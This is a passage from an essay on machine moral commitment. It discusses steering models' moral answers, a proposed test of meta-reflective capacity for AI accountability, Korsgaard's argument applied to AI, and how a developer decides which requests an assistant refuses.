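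The experiments on learned moral concepts don't settle whether any network has such a standpoint. Yu and colleagues could steer models' moral answers, but a pattern can influence a model's answers without being anything the model values. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a stricter test. He argues that an AI system can be accountable for its actions if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms, and that such commitment requires a "meta-reflective capacity" that researchers could test for. Roughly, the system must be able to adjust how it pursues a goal so that it keeps performing as well as its resources allow.

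Even a system that passed this test might be committed to bad norms. Korsgaard's argument would then apply only if the system could also step back from its goals and ask whether they give it reasons to act. If it could, and her argument succeeds, it would have to respect humanity whatever its training data contained. If it couldn't, the duty to prevent harm would fall on the people who built and used it.

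For Dasgupta, none of these standards would be the correct one. A developer who agreed with him would still have to decide which requests the assistant should refuse. She could consult the labellers, the users and her own conscience, but she couldn't expect to learn from any of them which moral concepts are the right ones to use.
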